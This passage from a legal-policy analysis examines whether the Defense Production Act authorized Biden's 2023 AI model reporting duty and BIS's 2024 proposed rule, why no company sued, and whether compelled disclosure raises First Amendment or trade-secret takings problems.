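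SIIA objected to BIS's plan to collect notices by email, pointing out that encrypting an attachment and sending its password in a separate email does little good if an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, with the data stored in an isolated system. BIS mainly offered the assurance that it would treat the reports as confidential under Section 705, but that section only restricts what officials disclose and doesn't protect against hackers. The problem was fixable, so it was a better argument for changing how BIS collected the reports than for abandoning them.

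The associations also wanted the rule to exempt the reports from FOIA requests. They were partly asking for reassurance, since Section 705 already restricted disclosure.

Their complaint about burden was weaker. The Chamber, CCIA and SIIA all said that BIS's estimate, about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, was too low. The Chamber said a report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build and test the models, forecast customer demand and handle legal questions. None of the three gave its own estimate. Even if the true figure had been ten times higher, each company would have needed about 3,300 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time employees, which a company able to afford a training run above the threshold could also afford.

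Less frequent reporting would also have made the rule less useful. A training run at the threshold could take only about a month, so a company filing annual notices could have decided on a run, completed it and released the model before its next notice was due. CCIA proposed letting companies confirm that nothing had changed about a model or cluster they had already reported, which would have saved work without this drawback.

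Critics also said the rule would hurt small companies. SIIA mentioned the burden on start-ups, and Mace feared the order would scare off new developers. In 2024 there was little evidence for this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the rule, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, describes the companies that might have to report as "well-resourced technology companies," and a start-up training ordinary models had nothing to report.

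Mozilla raised the more difficult case of a volunteer who contributes code to an open-source project that later crosses the threshold. The volunteer might not control the project or even know who started it, and the proposed rule did not make clear what obligations they would have to BIS. No volunteer project was likely to carry out a training run of that size soon, but BIS could have avoided the problem by placing the duty on whoever controls the run. BIS also needed to say when an idea counts as a plan because, as Mozilla noted, a start-up might discuss a large model long before it has the money to train one.

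Other opponents disliked AI regulation in general, so no redrafting would have satisfied them. Thierer told the hearing that the United States had let digital technologies be "born free" and should do the same with AI. Huddleston contrasted this "permissionless" tradition with a European approach in which innovators must first show that a product is safe. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already promised to fund candidates who shared his opposition to "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D." (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that a compute threshold counts.)

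Chilson also complained about the order's size. He calculated that it was 88 times as long as the median executive order and required 136 reports, guidelines and other products. But most of those were tasks for federal agencies, and the order's length doesn't affect whether the DPA allowed the reporting duties.

### Why did no company sue?

At least some companies answered the January 2024 survey. Arnold & Porter (2024), another law firm, noted that the proposed rule has provisions for "entities that completed" the survey. Commerce did not name them, so people outside the government can't be sure which developers complied. No company is known to have refused, and no company or association brought the court challenge that Szabo had predicted.

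One reason is that the most determined opponents had few grounds to sue. A federal court hears a challenge only from someone the government's action has harmed or is about to harm. The states and think tanks had no models to report. An association can sue on behalf of an affected member, but courts normally won't review a proposed rule, and BIS never issued a final one.

This does not explain why the companies themselves did not sue. The survey was mandatory, so each recipient had a concrete demand to challenge from January 26. If Amazon, Google or Meta received it, which seems likely, NetChoice may also have been able to sue on that member's behalf.

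A better explanation is that companies had little to gain from suing. Answering the survey took staff time, while a lawsuit would have cost money and drawn public attention to information the company did not want to disclose. The order did not let Commerce block a release, so a company that won outright would have avoided only some paperwork and the risk of a leak. Any precedent would have been worth more, because it could have stopped a future president from making harsher demands, but every other company would have shared that benefit without paying for the case.

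Several large developers had also voluntarily promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models and be more open about the risks. Connolly listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. Suing a few months later over a duty to report test results would have looked inconsistent.

*Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), written for the trade association NetChoice after Trump revoked the order, argues that the federal government had used its "enormous leverage" to make companies adopt its policies, so promises like these were never really voluntary. Companies may well have feared antagonizing an administration that was also a customer and an antitrust enforcer. But Hedger gives no example of a developer that wanted to challenge the reporting duty and held back for this reason, and companies that had no objection to the reports wouldn't have challenged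 it either.

Doubts about winning were probably not the main reason nobody sued over the reports, though they may have contributed. In January 2024 the Supreme Court was considering whether to overturn *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the case's effect on the order was "potentially huge." The Court ended *Chevron* deference that June, which made it generally easier to challenge federal agencies, but still nobody sued.

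The associations' October comments also don't look like preparation for a lawsuit. Courts often refuse to consider an objection to a rule if nobody raised it during the comment period, so a group planning to sue would normally include its legal argument in its comments.

By then, companies that objected to the rule had good reason to wait. The presidential election was less than four weeks after the comment deadline, and one of the two main candidates, Donald Trump, had promised to scrap the order. Companies could put off deciding whether to sue until BIS made the rule final, and after Trump won, they could expect that BIS never would.

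## Does the Defense Production Act allow compelled reporting about AI models?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) probably authorized most of the reports that Biden demanded in 2023. It is a weaker basis for questions that have little to do with what industry can supply for national defense, such as whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. It is also a weak basis for a permanent reporting duty whose subjects the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could expand at will. No court has ruled on these points.

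### What Section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act section listed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president obtain information from "any person" "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He can demand reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for "the enforcement or the administration" of the act, or of regulations and orders under it.

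In 2003, Congress added a sentence specifying that the power "includes" collecting information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense.

Much of the legal dispute is about how these two sentences fit together. The word "includes" normally introduces an example, so the president can probably collect information for other purposes. But those purposes have to involve enforcing or administering the act. Neither sentence lets him demand information simply because it would help the government make good AI policy.

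Congress also requires officials, before using the power, to define the "scope and purpose" of their inquiry and make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The president must write these safeguards into regulations. Section 704, which lets him issue regulations under the act, makes those regulations subject to a separate section on public participation.

The government can prosecute a company that willfully refuses to report, ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, or seek an injunction against any violation of the act. In any of these proceedings, the company could argue that Section 705 did not authorize the demand.

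Courts have usually deferred to the government in such disputes. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made salt producers file reports with the Federal Trade Commission on how they were complying with an earlier ruling. The Court held that such an order is valid if the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. BIS could easily have shown that its questions were relevant to AI and defense, but it would have had more difficulty showing that it had authority to ask all of them and that its demand was definite enough.

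The reporting power in Section 705 lasts while the DPA is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter," which gives the government an argument for demanding reports even after the act lapses. But the act's expiry clause covers Section 705 itself, so a company could argue that the two extra years expire too. The government would reply that this reading leaves the two-year phrase with no effect. If Congress misses its December 11 deadline for renewing the act, BIS might therefore keep more of its power to demand reports than other officials keep of their power to place new priority orders.

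### The argument that Biden overreached

The critics' main argument is that the DPA deals with production, while Biden wanted to know whether AI models were safe. Chilson told Congress that the act addresses one danger, a threat to "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services." Nobody claimed that AI was in short supply. He noted that the government mostly uses Section 705 to find out where to spend money on expanding production. Biden's order, by contrast, reached companies that might have no government contract. It also cited the DPA without naming a section, although BIS later relied on Section 705.

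Mehra (2025) makes this argument more fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She accepts that Section 705 gives the president a lot of discretion, but only to administer the act, which she reads as meant to ensure that critical goods and services are available for national defense. She says earlier presidents used the act for tangible needs such as minerals, pipelines and vaccines, whereas Biden used it to collect "abstract knowledge" about an industry with no shortage.

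Her reading is narrow enough to rule out several other uses of the DPA. She thinks Trump exceeded the act in 2020 when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open, and that Biden did so in 2022 when he used it to speed up baby formula production. Both orders concerned physical goods in short supply, but she still considers them too remote from national defense. A court that agreed with her would overturn much of what both parties have done with the act.

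Another objection is that the reporting duty was continuous. BIS's earlier industry assessments were usually single studies that ended in a report, while the 2024 rule had no end date. Chilson believed the act required an emergency, and he took the word "ongoing" in Biden's order as a sign that the administration saw no end to it.

Critics also objected that Biden had acted while Congress was still considering AI bills. Mehra cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as evidence of the subject's political importance.

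The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) made the overreach argument in a formal comment to BIS that October and asked the agency to withdraw the rule. The government therefore could not easily have argued in court that nobody had raised the objection.

### The argument for the reporting duty

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, gives the most direct reply. He works at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that favors government access to safety information. He points out that nothing in the DPA prevents a Section 705 survey from being continuous or limits the act to increasing military production. The act also lets the president require "the keeping of such records," which gives his argument some support he doesn't mention, since a duty to keep records normally continues over time.

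The objection that a rule has no end date is also weakened by the fact that Section 705 is temporary. Congress has to renew the power regularly whether or not a rule has its own expiry date.

The act's broad definition of national defense also helps the government, especially because it includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration." Critical infrastructure includes computer systems whose destruction would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. Congress added critical infrastructure to the definition in 2003, in the same law that confirmed the power to conduct industry studies. A model that can find flaws in the power grid's software is plainly relevant to this kind of defense.

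Presidents of both parties have relied on this breadth. Bullock notes that the government has used the DPA to keep natural gas flowing to California in the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, and to stop Chinese buyers from acquiring American semiconductor companies. BIS has also long conducted mandatory industry surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994. These precedents show that the act covers more than weapons and that AI is a permissible subject, but they do not show that BIS can require quarterly safety reports.

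James Baker, a former military appeals judge, examined the DPA as a tool for governing AI in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Bullock quotes his conclusion that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong." But Baker predicted that using it on private AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy." His support is somewhat more persuasive because he was much more skeptical of the broadest readings of Title I, as Rozenshtein noted during the dispute with Anthropic.

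Section 705 of the DPA was controversial before it was applied to AI. In 1992, after signing a bill to renew the DPA, President George H. W. Bush said that using the section in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into Americans' lives. In 2003, Congress expressly confirmed that the section covers industry studies. That makes it hard to argue that peacetime surveys are unlawful, though it doesn't settle how broad a survey can be.

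The government's hardest task would have been to show that the reports were connected to administering the act. BIS said it needed the information to decide whether the government should stimulate development of more large models. This is a good reason, because officials need to know what companies can already make before they spend Title III money on more. BIS also wanted to know whether models would work safely and reliably in military equipment. An aircraft engine's failure rate is part of what the Pentagon needs to know about its supplier's capability, and the same is true of a model that helps operate a weapon.

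That reasoning does not cover everything, since a model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen reveals little about whether American companies can supply the military. The *Compliance* provisions of FEMA's DPA rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, show a more conventional use of the information power. They let the agency conduct audits and demand information to enforce or administer the act. Biden's reporting requirement, by contrast, did not support any priority order or subsidy program.

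Mehra makes the gap look larger than it was by attributing to the reporting duty aims from other parts of the order, such as labeling AI-generated content and reducing fraud and discrimination. Section 4.2 had the narrower stated purpose of ensuring the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The wording about availability was probably meant to fit the duty to a law about supply.

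She also concedes that courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She even proposes using the DPA to make developers evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks, which would interfere with a company's product far more than a report would. She therefore disagrees with Bullock mostly about the reasons for collecting information and how closely the questions must fit them.

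The AI bills that were pending in Congress matter less. A bill that has not passed does not change the meaning of an existing law, and Section 705 applies to "any person" without listing industries. Truman was in a worse position in the 1952 steel seizure case because Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures when it wrote a labor law five years earlier, whereas it had never voted down mandatory reports on AI training.

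### What did *Loper Bright* change?

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even if it is ambiguous. After that ruling, BIS could not have won a case by showing only that its interpretation of Section 705 was reasonable.

But the ruling also allows for statutes that give an agency discretion, often through a word such as "appropriate." Judges then identify the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned properly within them. Section 705 includes both "appropriate" and "in his discretion." A judge would therefore decide independently what counts as administering the act or studying the industrial base. Within those limits, the president would still have considerable freedom to choose what to ask, and probably how often.

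Judges can also give weight to an interpretation the government has held consistently for a long time. This would help BIS defend an ordinary industry survey more than a requirement to report quarterly on model safety.

Mehra suggests how a court might test the connection. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court reviewed President Bill Clinton's order under a government purchasing law. That law also let the president do what he considered necessary, and she emphasizes that the court required a clear "nexus" between the order and the law's purposes. The precedent is weaker than she implies, because the court struck down the order for conflicting with federal labor law. Still, courts seem likely to apply some test of this kind, since otherwise the words about administering the DPA would not limit anything.

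### How far does the tariff ruling carry over?

The major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress, is the best-known threat to broad executive power under old statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the Court is particularly suspicious when an agency discovers an "unheralded power" in a long-standing law.

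The Court ruled 6–3 in February 2026 against the tariffs Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine was unnecessary. Justices Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have upheld the tariffs.

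The part of Roberts's opinion on the major questions doctrine is therefore not binding. Rozenshtein was too quick to say that the Court used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs.

The binding part of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) rested on the wording of IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" imports but does not mention tariffs. The majority found that the government could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Section 705 has no comparable gap, because it expressly lets the president require reports. The majority also said that IEEPA lacks the sweeping language of a trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary." Section 705 is closer to the trade law, because it includes the words "in his discretion."

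This comparison supports only the government's power to demand information. Critics could use the same close reading of the text to argue that reports on biological dangers are not "industry studies" and do not help anyone administer the DPA.

The three justices who used the major questions doctrine gave several reasons that apply poorly to reporting requirements. Tariffs are a tax, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The tariffs also involved far more money than earlier cases. Roberts cited projections that they would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, compared with $430 billion in a case about student debt and nearly $50 billion in one about evictions.

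BIS estimated that the reports would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. Even at ten times that estimate and $500 an hour, the combined cost would have been $25 million a year. Mehra gives no dollar estimate. She says compliance could delay new products, though no release needed BIS's approval.

Critics have a better argument that the power would be too broad. If safety reports count as administering the DPA whenever a product might matter to national defense, a president could demand continuing reports from makers of cars, drugs or ordinary software. Roberts objected to the tariffs partly because Trump claimed a power with no limit on amount, duration or scope. BIS invited a similar objection by reserving the right to ask about subjects it had not listed.

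The history of Section 705 offers mixed support for compelled reporting about AI models. Chief Justice Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in nearly half a century. Mandatory industry surveys under Section 705, by contrast, are routine, and the 1994 AI assessment makes the subject less novel, but the continuous safety reports were new.

The justices' votes in a reporting case are hard to predict, but their opinions give some indication. Barrett looks for a statute's most natural meaning and accepts "less obvious" clues that Congress intended to delegate a major power. She could easily uphold reporting requirements that fit the words of Section 705. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson don't use the major questions doctrine, though they also read IEEPA narrowly when its context supported that reading.

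Kavanaugh wrote for the three dissenters that the doctrine has no proper role in foreign policy or national security, where Congress usually wants the president to have flexibility. The government would quote him to defend the DPA. But he relied heavily on a distinction between foreign and domestic affairs, and a reporting duty on American companies training models at home is largely domestic.

Law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the tariff case left the major questions doctrine looking "more tenuous." He considers Justice Barrett's remaining support for it "nominal at best." His account of the opinions seems right, so opponents of AI reporting should not depend on the doctrine. Their more reliable argument is the ordinary one that some of the reporting questions did not help anyone administer the DPA.

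### Which parts were safest, and what would a narrower rule need?

A court could uphold some questions in the reporting requirement and strike down others, depending on how closely each was connected to the Defense Production Act.

| Part of the duty | Connection to Section 705 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Size and location of computing clusters | Measures industrial capacity directly | Safest |
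| Current and planned training | Shows which companies can build advanced models | Fairly safe |
| Ownership and protection of weights | Shows whether rivals could steal or sabotage technology used by military suppliers | Fairly safe |
| Red-team results on cyberattacks | Relevant to military software and critical infrastructure | Defensible |
| Red-team results on biological weapons and self-replication | Concerns a model's dangers more than industry's capacity | Exposed |
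| Questions on unlisted subjects, with no end date | BIS had not defined the full scope in advance | Most exposed |

The form of the demand also mattered. The January 2024 survey probably covered many of the same subjects as the proposed rule, but it was legally safer because it resembled the one-time studies that BIS already conducted.

A narrower rule would need to name Section 705 and explain which decision under the DPA each question would inform. For example, BIS could ask about clusters to decide whether Title III money should go toward computing capacity, and about reliability to judge whether military suppliers could depend on a model. This would meet Mehra's demand for a concrete connection with national defense. She also wants such an order to target specific, identifiable threats, but the statute's text doesn't require that, and a study of industrial capability can be useful even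 if it finds no threat.

BIS would also need a closed list of subjects, and would need to hold a new notice and comment period before adding any. It should first check what other agencies know, because Section 705 requires this and the leading AI companies already shared some safety information voluntarily. BIS could reasonably find that information inadequate, since each company chose what to disclose. Limiting the reporting to a fixed term, perhaps two years, and then publishing an assessment would make the reports look more like an industry study.

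OpenAI and Anthropic, which the rule would probably have covered, asked for changes in this direction. According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure the availability of safe and reliable AI. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of every quarter, and for more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the information. Neither company disputed that the government could require reports.

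Presenting the rule as a response to China or another foreign threat would help less than Mehra expects. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to exempt tariffs from the major questions doctrine just because they affected foreign affairs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* likewise argues that where the president has no power of his own, only what Congress authorized matters. A foreign threat might make a court more sympathetic, but the rule's questions would still have to fall within Section 705.

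The biological tests would be the hardest to keep. BIS could argue that it needed the results to plan production of vaccines and protective equipment. The act covers emergency preparedness, and both Trump and Biden used it for medical supplies during Covid-19. The connection is real but indirect, and Mehra would probably reject it because she thinks Biden already exceeded the act by using it to plan for pandemics that had not yet begun.

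## Does compelled disclosure violate free speech or trade secret rights?

Even if Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) authorized the 2023 reports, a company could argue that they were unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. The Fifth Amendment makes the government pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. A confidential demand for facts, such as the size of a training run, would probably survive both objections, but a demand for a company's opinion of its model's dangers is easier to challenge. The best evidence comes from lawsuits over state disclosure laws.

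### Which First Amendment test would a court use?

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. When a company challenges a disclosure law, the result depends heavily on which of three tests the judge applies.

Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that compel speech, because dictating what someone must say regulates the content of speech. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

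Commercial speech gets less protection. The Supreme Court usually defines it as speech that only proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. In close cases, judges also consider whether the speech refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Under the intermediate scrutiny of *Central Hudson* (1980), a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and demand no more than necessary.

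The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned an Ohio rule that made lawyers disclose details of their fees in advertisements. Under it, the government can require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the requirement is reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most laws they review under this test.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026). That became less certain after the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra* in 2018. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice did not concern the centers'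 own services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic."

Companies now argue that a factual disclosure can still be too controversial for the lenient test. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has treated scientific disputes as controversies, as well as political ones. In 2019 it upheld a notice about cell phone radiation, but later panels rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

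Scientists also disagree about how much a language model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so requiring companies to publish a warning in the government's words would be vulnerable in that court. Requiring them to publish a test score is safer, since a company can report a score without endorsing any conclusion about the danger. *Zauderer* may not last in its present form, because Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Supreme Court to reconsider it, according to the think tank AEI.

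### Facts and opinions in *X Corp. v. Bonta*

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a reporting duty can compel companies to express opinions. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, misinformation and foreign political interference, and to give statistics on the posts they had flagged. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information risked a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

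The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit reversed him on the reports about the six categories. It accepted that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but held that a company's opinions about those terms and its reasons for them are not. A company takes a position on a heated political question whether it defines hate speech or declines to define it.

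California replied that it only wanted transparency for consumers. The judges thought this would justify too much, because a state could use the same reasoning to make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations, which some customers would want to know.

The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the reporting requirement probably failed because California had narrower options. The state could have asked whether a company moderated certain kinds of content without asking how the company defined them, or requested a sample of removed posts. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to publish their terms and describe how they enforce them if the requirement did not mention political categories.

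The decision came out on September 4, 2024, five days before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its proposed rule on AI reporting. It does little to undermine most of that rule, because the location of a computing cluster and the security around a model's weights are not political opinions. A question about whether a company would "pause" development, which BIS had apparently asked in its January survey, is more open to challenge because the answer can reveal the company's view of how society should handle AI.

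### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The closest AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The first deadline was January 1, 2026. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

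Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over AB 2013, the state's AI training data law. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime." On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

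The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of Bernal's reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer used medical data. xAI claimed that California was trying to influence its models' viewpoints, citing language about biased data. Bernal noted that this language came from a labor group that supported the bill, and that the law itself does not regulate what models produce.

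The judge was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under intermediate scrutiny, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but he did not find it likely. California might still have to prove that dataset summaries help consumers and that asking developers fewer questions would not help as much. The ruling therefore gives AI disclosure laws only modest support.

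Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. xAI had argued that the 12 topics were not a complete list, so it could not know what else to publish. He answered that a law can be clear enough with no list at all. This weakens a constitutional challenge to BIS's plan to ask about unlisted subjects, although Section 705's requirement that officials define an inquiry's scope would still be an obstacle to that plan.

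xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side, which it describes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

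Applying strict scrutiny to such general facts would be a serious problem for public disclosure laws, including the state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety information. It would affect a federal survey less directly, because BIS did not plan to publish the answers.

### Does it matter if only the government reads the report?

Requiring companies to write reports can raise First Amendment problems even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered another California law, which required online businesses to assess in a report whether their products could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court found that they were still compelled speech, applied strict scrutiny, and held that the requirement probably failed.

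It supported the point about confidentiality with *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' lists of major donors. The same foundation later sued for records about Biden's use of the DPA. California had promised to keep the lists private but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. But the case was about freedom of association and the danger that donors would be harassed, so it applies less naturally to an AI company's technical reports.

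The Ninth Circuit also did not rule out other kinds of risk report, writing that a duty to measure certain risks and disclose them to the government "might not create a problem." The judges were troubled that businesses had to decide which speech was harmful to children and then restrict it. They contrasted this with a state privacy rule that makes companies report how many requests they receive to delete or correct personal data. Like the privacy rule, Biden's order required companies to report facts, and it did not tell them to suppress anything.

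Confidentiality might also make it harder for the government to get the lower standards that apply to commercial speech, even though a confidential report burdens a company less than a public one. Bernal treated xAI's summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them to compare products. No customer would read a confidential report to BIS, and a report on planned training describes a model that nobody can buy yet.

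The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) partly solves this problem. Oregon requires drug makers to report to a state agency when they sharply raise the price of an expensive drug. They must disclose costs, revenue and profits, and explain what led to the increase. The court classified all of these disclosures as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech.

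*What you don't know can hurt you*, from the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes that government reporting duties now get strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they require a political or ideological statement. That is a reasonable reading of the three decisions, but Oregon's law is an imperfect match for the DPA reports because it covers drugs already on sale and the state publishes most of the information. In February 2026, the drug makers asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision.

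In an older but closer case from Washington, DC, *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, even confidentially. The federal appeals court ruled against the firm, partly because only the agency would see the report. Opponents of a BIS rule could have sued in either city, so the government could not count on the friendlier precedent. Still, it would have a good chance in both courts if it asked for facts, because regulators routinely collect confidential information from companies and judges would be reluctant to apply strict scrutiny every time.

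### Could disclosure take a trade secret?

AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that other forms of protection often don't fit. Copyright requires a human author, but a model's weights come from a mathematical process. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, and much of the progress in AI comes from better data and accumulated know-how. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public.

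The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data to register its pesticides, and the agency could use that data when it considered competitors' products. Using or disclosing data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law then guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978 the law stated how the agency might use companies' data, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted from then on.

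Courts usually judge claims that a regulation has taken property by the three factors of *Penn Central* (1978): how much value the owner lost, whether the government upset reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and the character of the government's action. A regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value can count as a taking without this balancing.

Judges disagree about how to apply these rules to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. One judge in the majority thought publication would wipe out the companies' property. Another thought the wipeout rule applied only to land, but still found a taking under *Penn Central*. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

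xAI used both theories against AB 2013, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the wipeout claim its most aggressive. Bernal did not have to choose between them, because xAI had not shown that the summaries would reveal any particular secret. He criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry," as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI may have a better argument about older models. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022, and the law firm Jones Walker notes that their developers had no warning of the duty when they invested.

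A confidential report to BIS would be much harder to challenge as a taking, because competitors still would not know the company's secret. The company would have a serious claim only if the government published the information or perhaps used it to help a rival. Even then, the Fifth Amendment requires payment for a taking but does not forbid it, and federal law already lets companies seek compensation from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. A judge would therefore be unlikely to block the reports in advance.

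### How well does the DPA protect the information?

Section 705 protects information that a company asks to keep confidential or that the president considers confidential. An official who willfully discloses it faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The president can lift the protection by determining that withholding the information would harm national defense.

This promise of confidentiality makes the reports easier to defend under the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that confidentiality can help show narrow tailoring, though in that case it also undermined California's claim to be informing the public. The DPA reports were not meant to inform the public, since the government wanted the information for itself.

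The promise would also strengthen a company's claim for compensation if the government broke it. The claim would be like Monsanto's for the years when the law guaranteed secrecy. It might be stronger than Monsanto's, because Monsanto submitted data to get permission to sell a product, while Biden's order compelled reports and gave nothing in return.

The national defense exception weakens the claim. A president might use it to warn power companies about a flaw that a model had found in their software, and then argue that the statute had always allowed this. A similar argument succeeded in *Stolfi*, where the Ninth Circuit found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported drug makers' challenge to an exception that lets Oregon publish their trade secrets when the public interest requires it. Judge Bea agreed on this point because Oregon's trade secret laws had long included such an exception.

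Drug makers also claimed secrecy often in their reports to Oregon. By May 2020 they had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report, and the state had never published any of the information they claimed as secret. Companies would probably have asked BIS to keep most of their answers secret too.

If Congress lets the DPA lapse, the confidentiality rule may lapse along with the rest of Section 705. Permanent laws would still give companies some protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from mandatory disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorization.

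The risk of theft that critics raised against BIS's plan would remain. In 2015 the government revealed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A thief could have used the security details in BIS's files to plan a theft from the company itself, but could not have copied a model from the files, which would not have contained any weights.

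Musser warns that even general information about how a developer collects data can help attackers plant misleading material where the developer will find it, a technique known as data poisoning. If hackers stole a company's secrets, the company would probably get no compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because the government would not have taken them.

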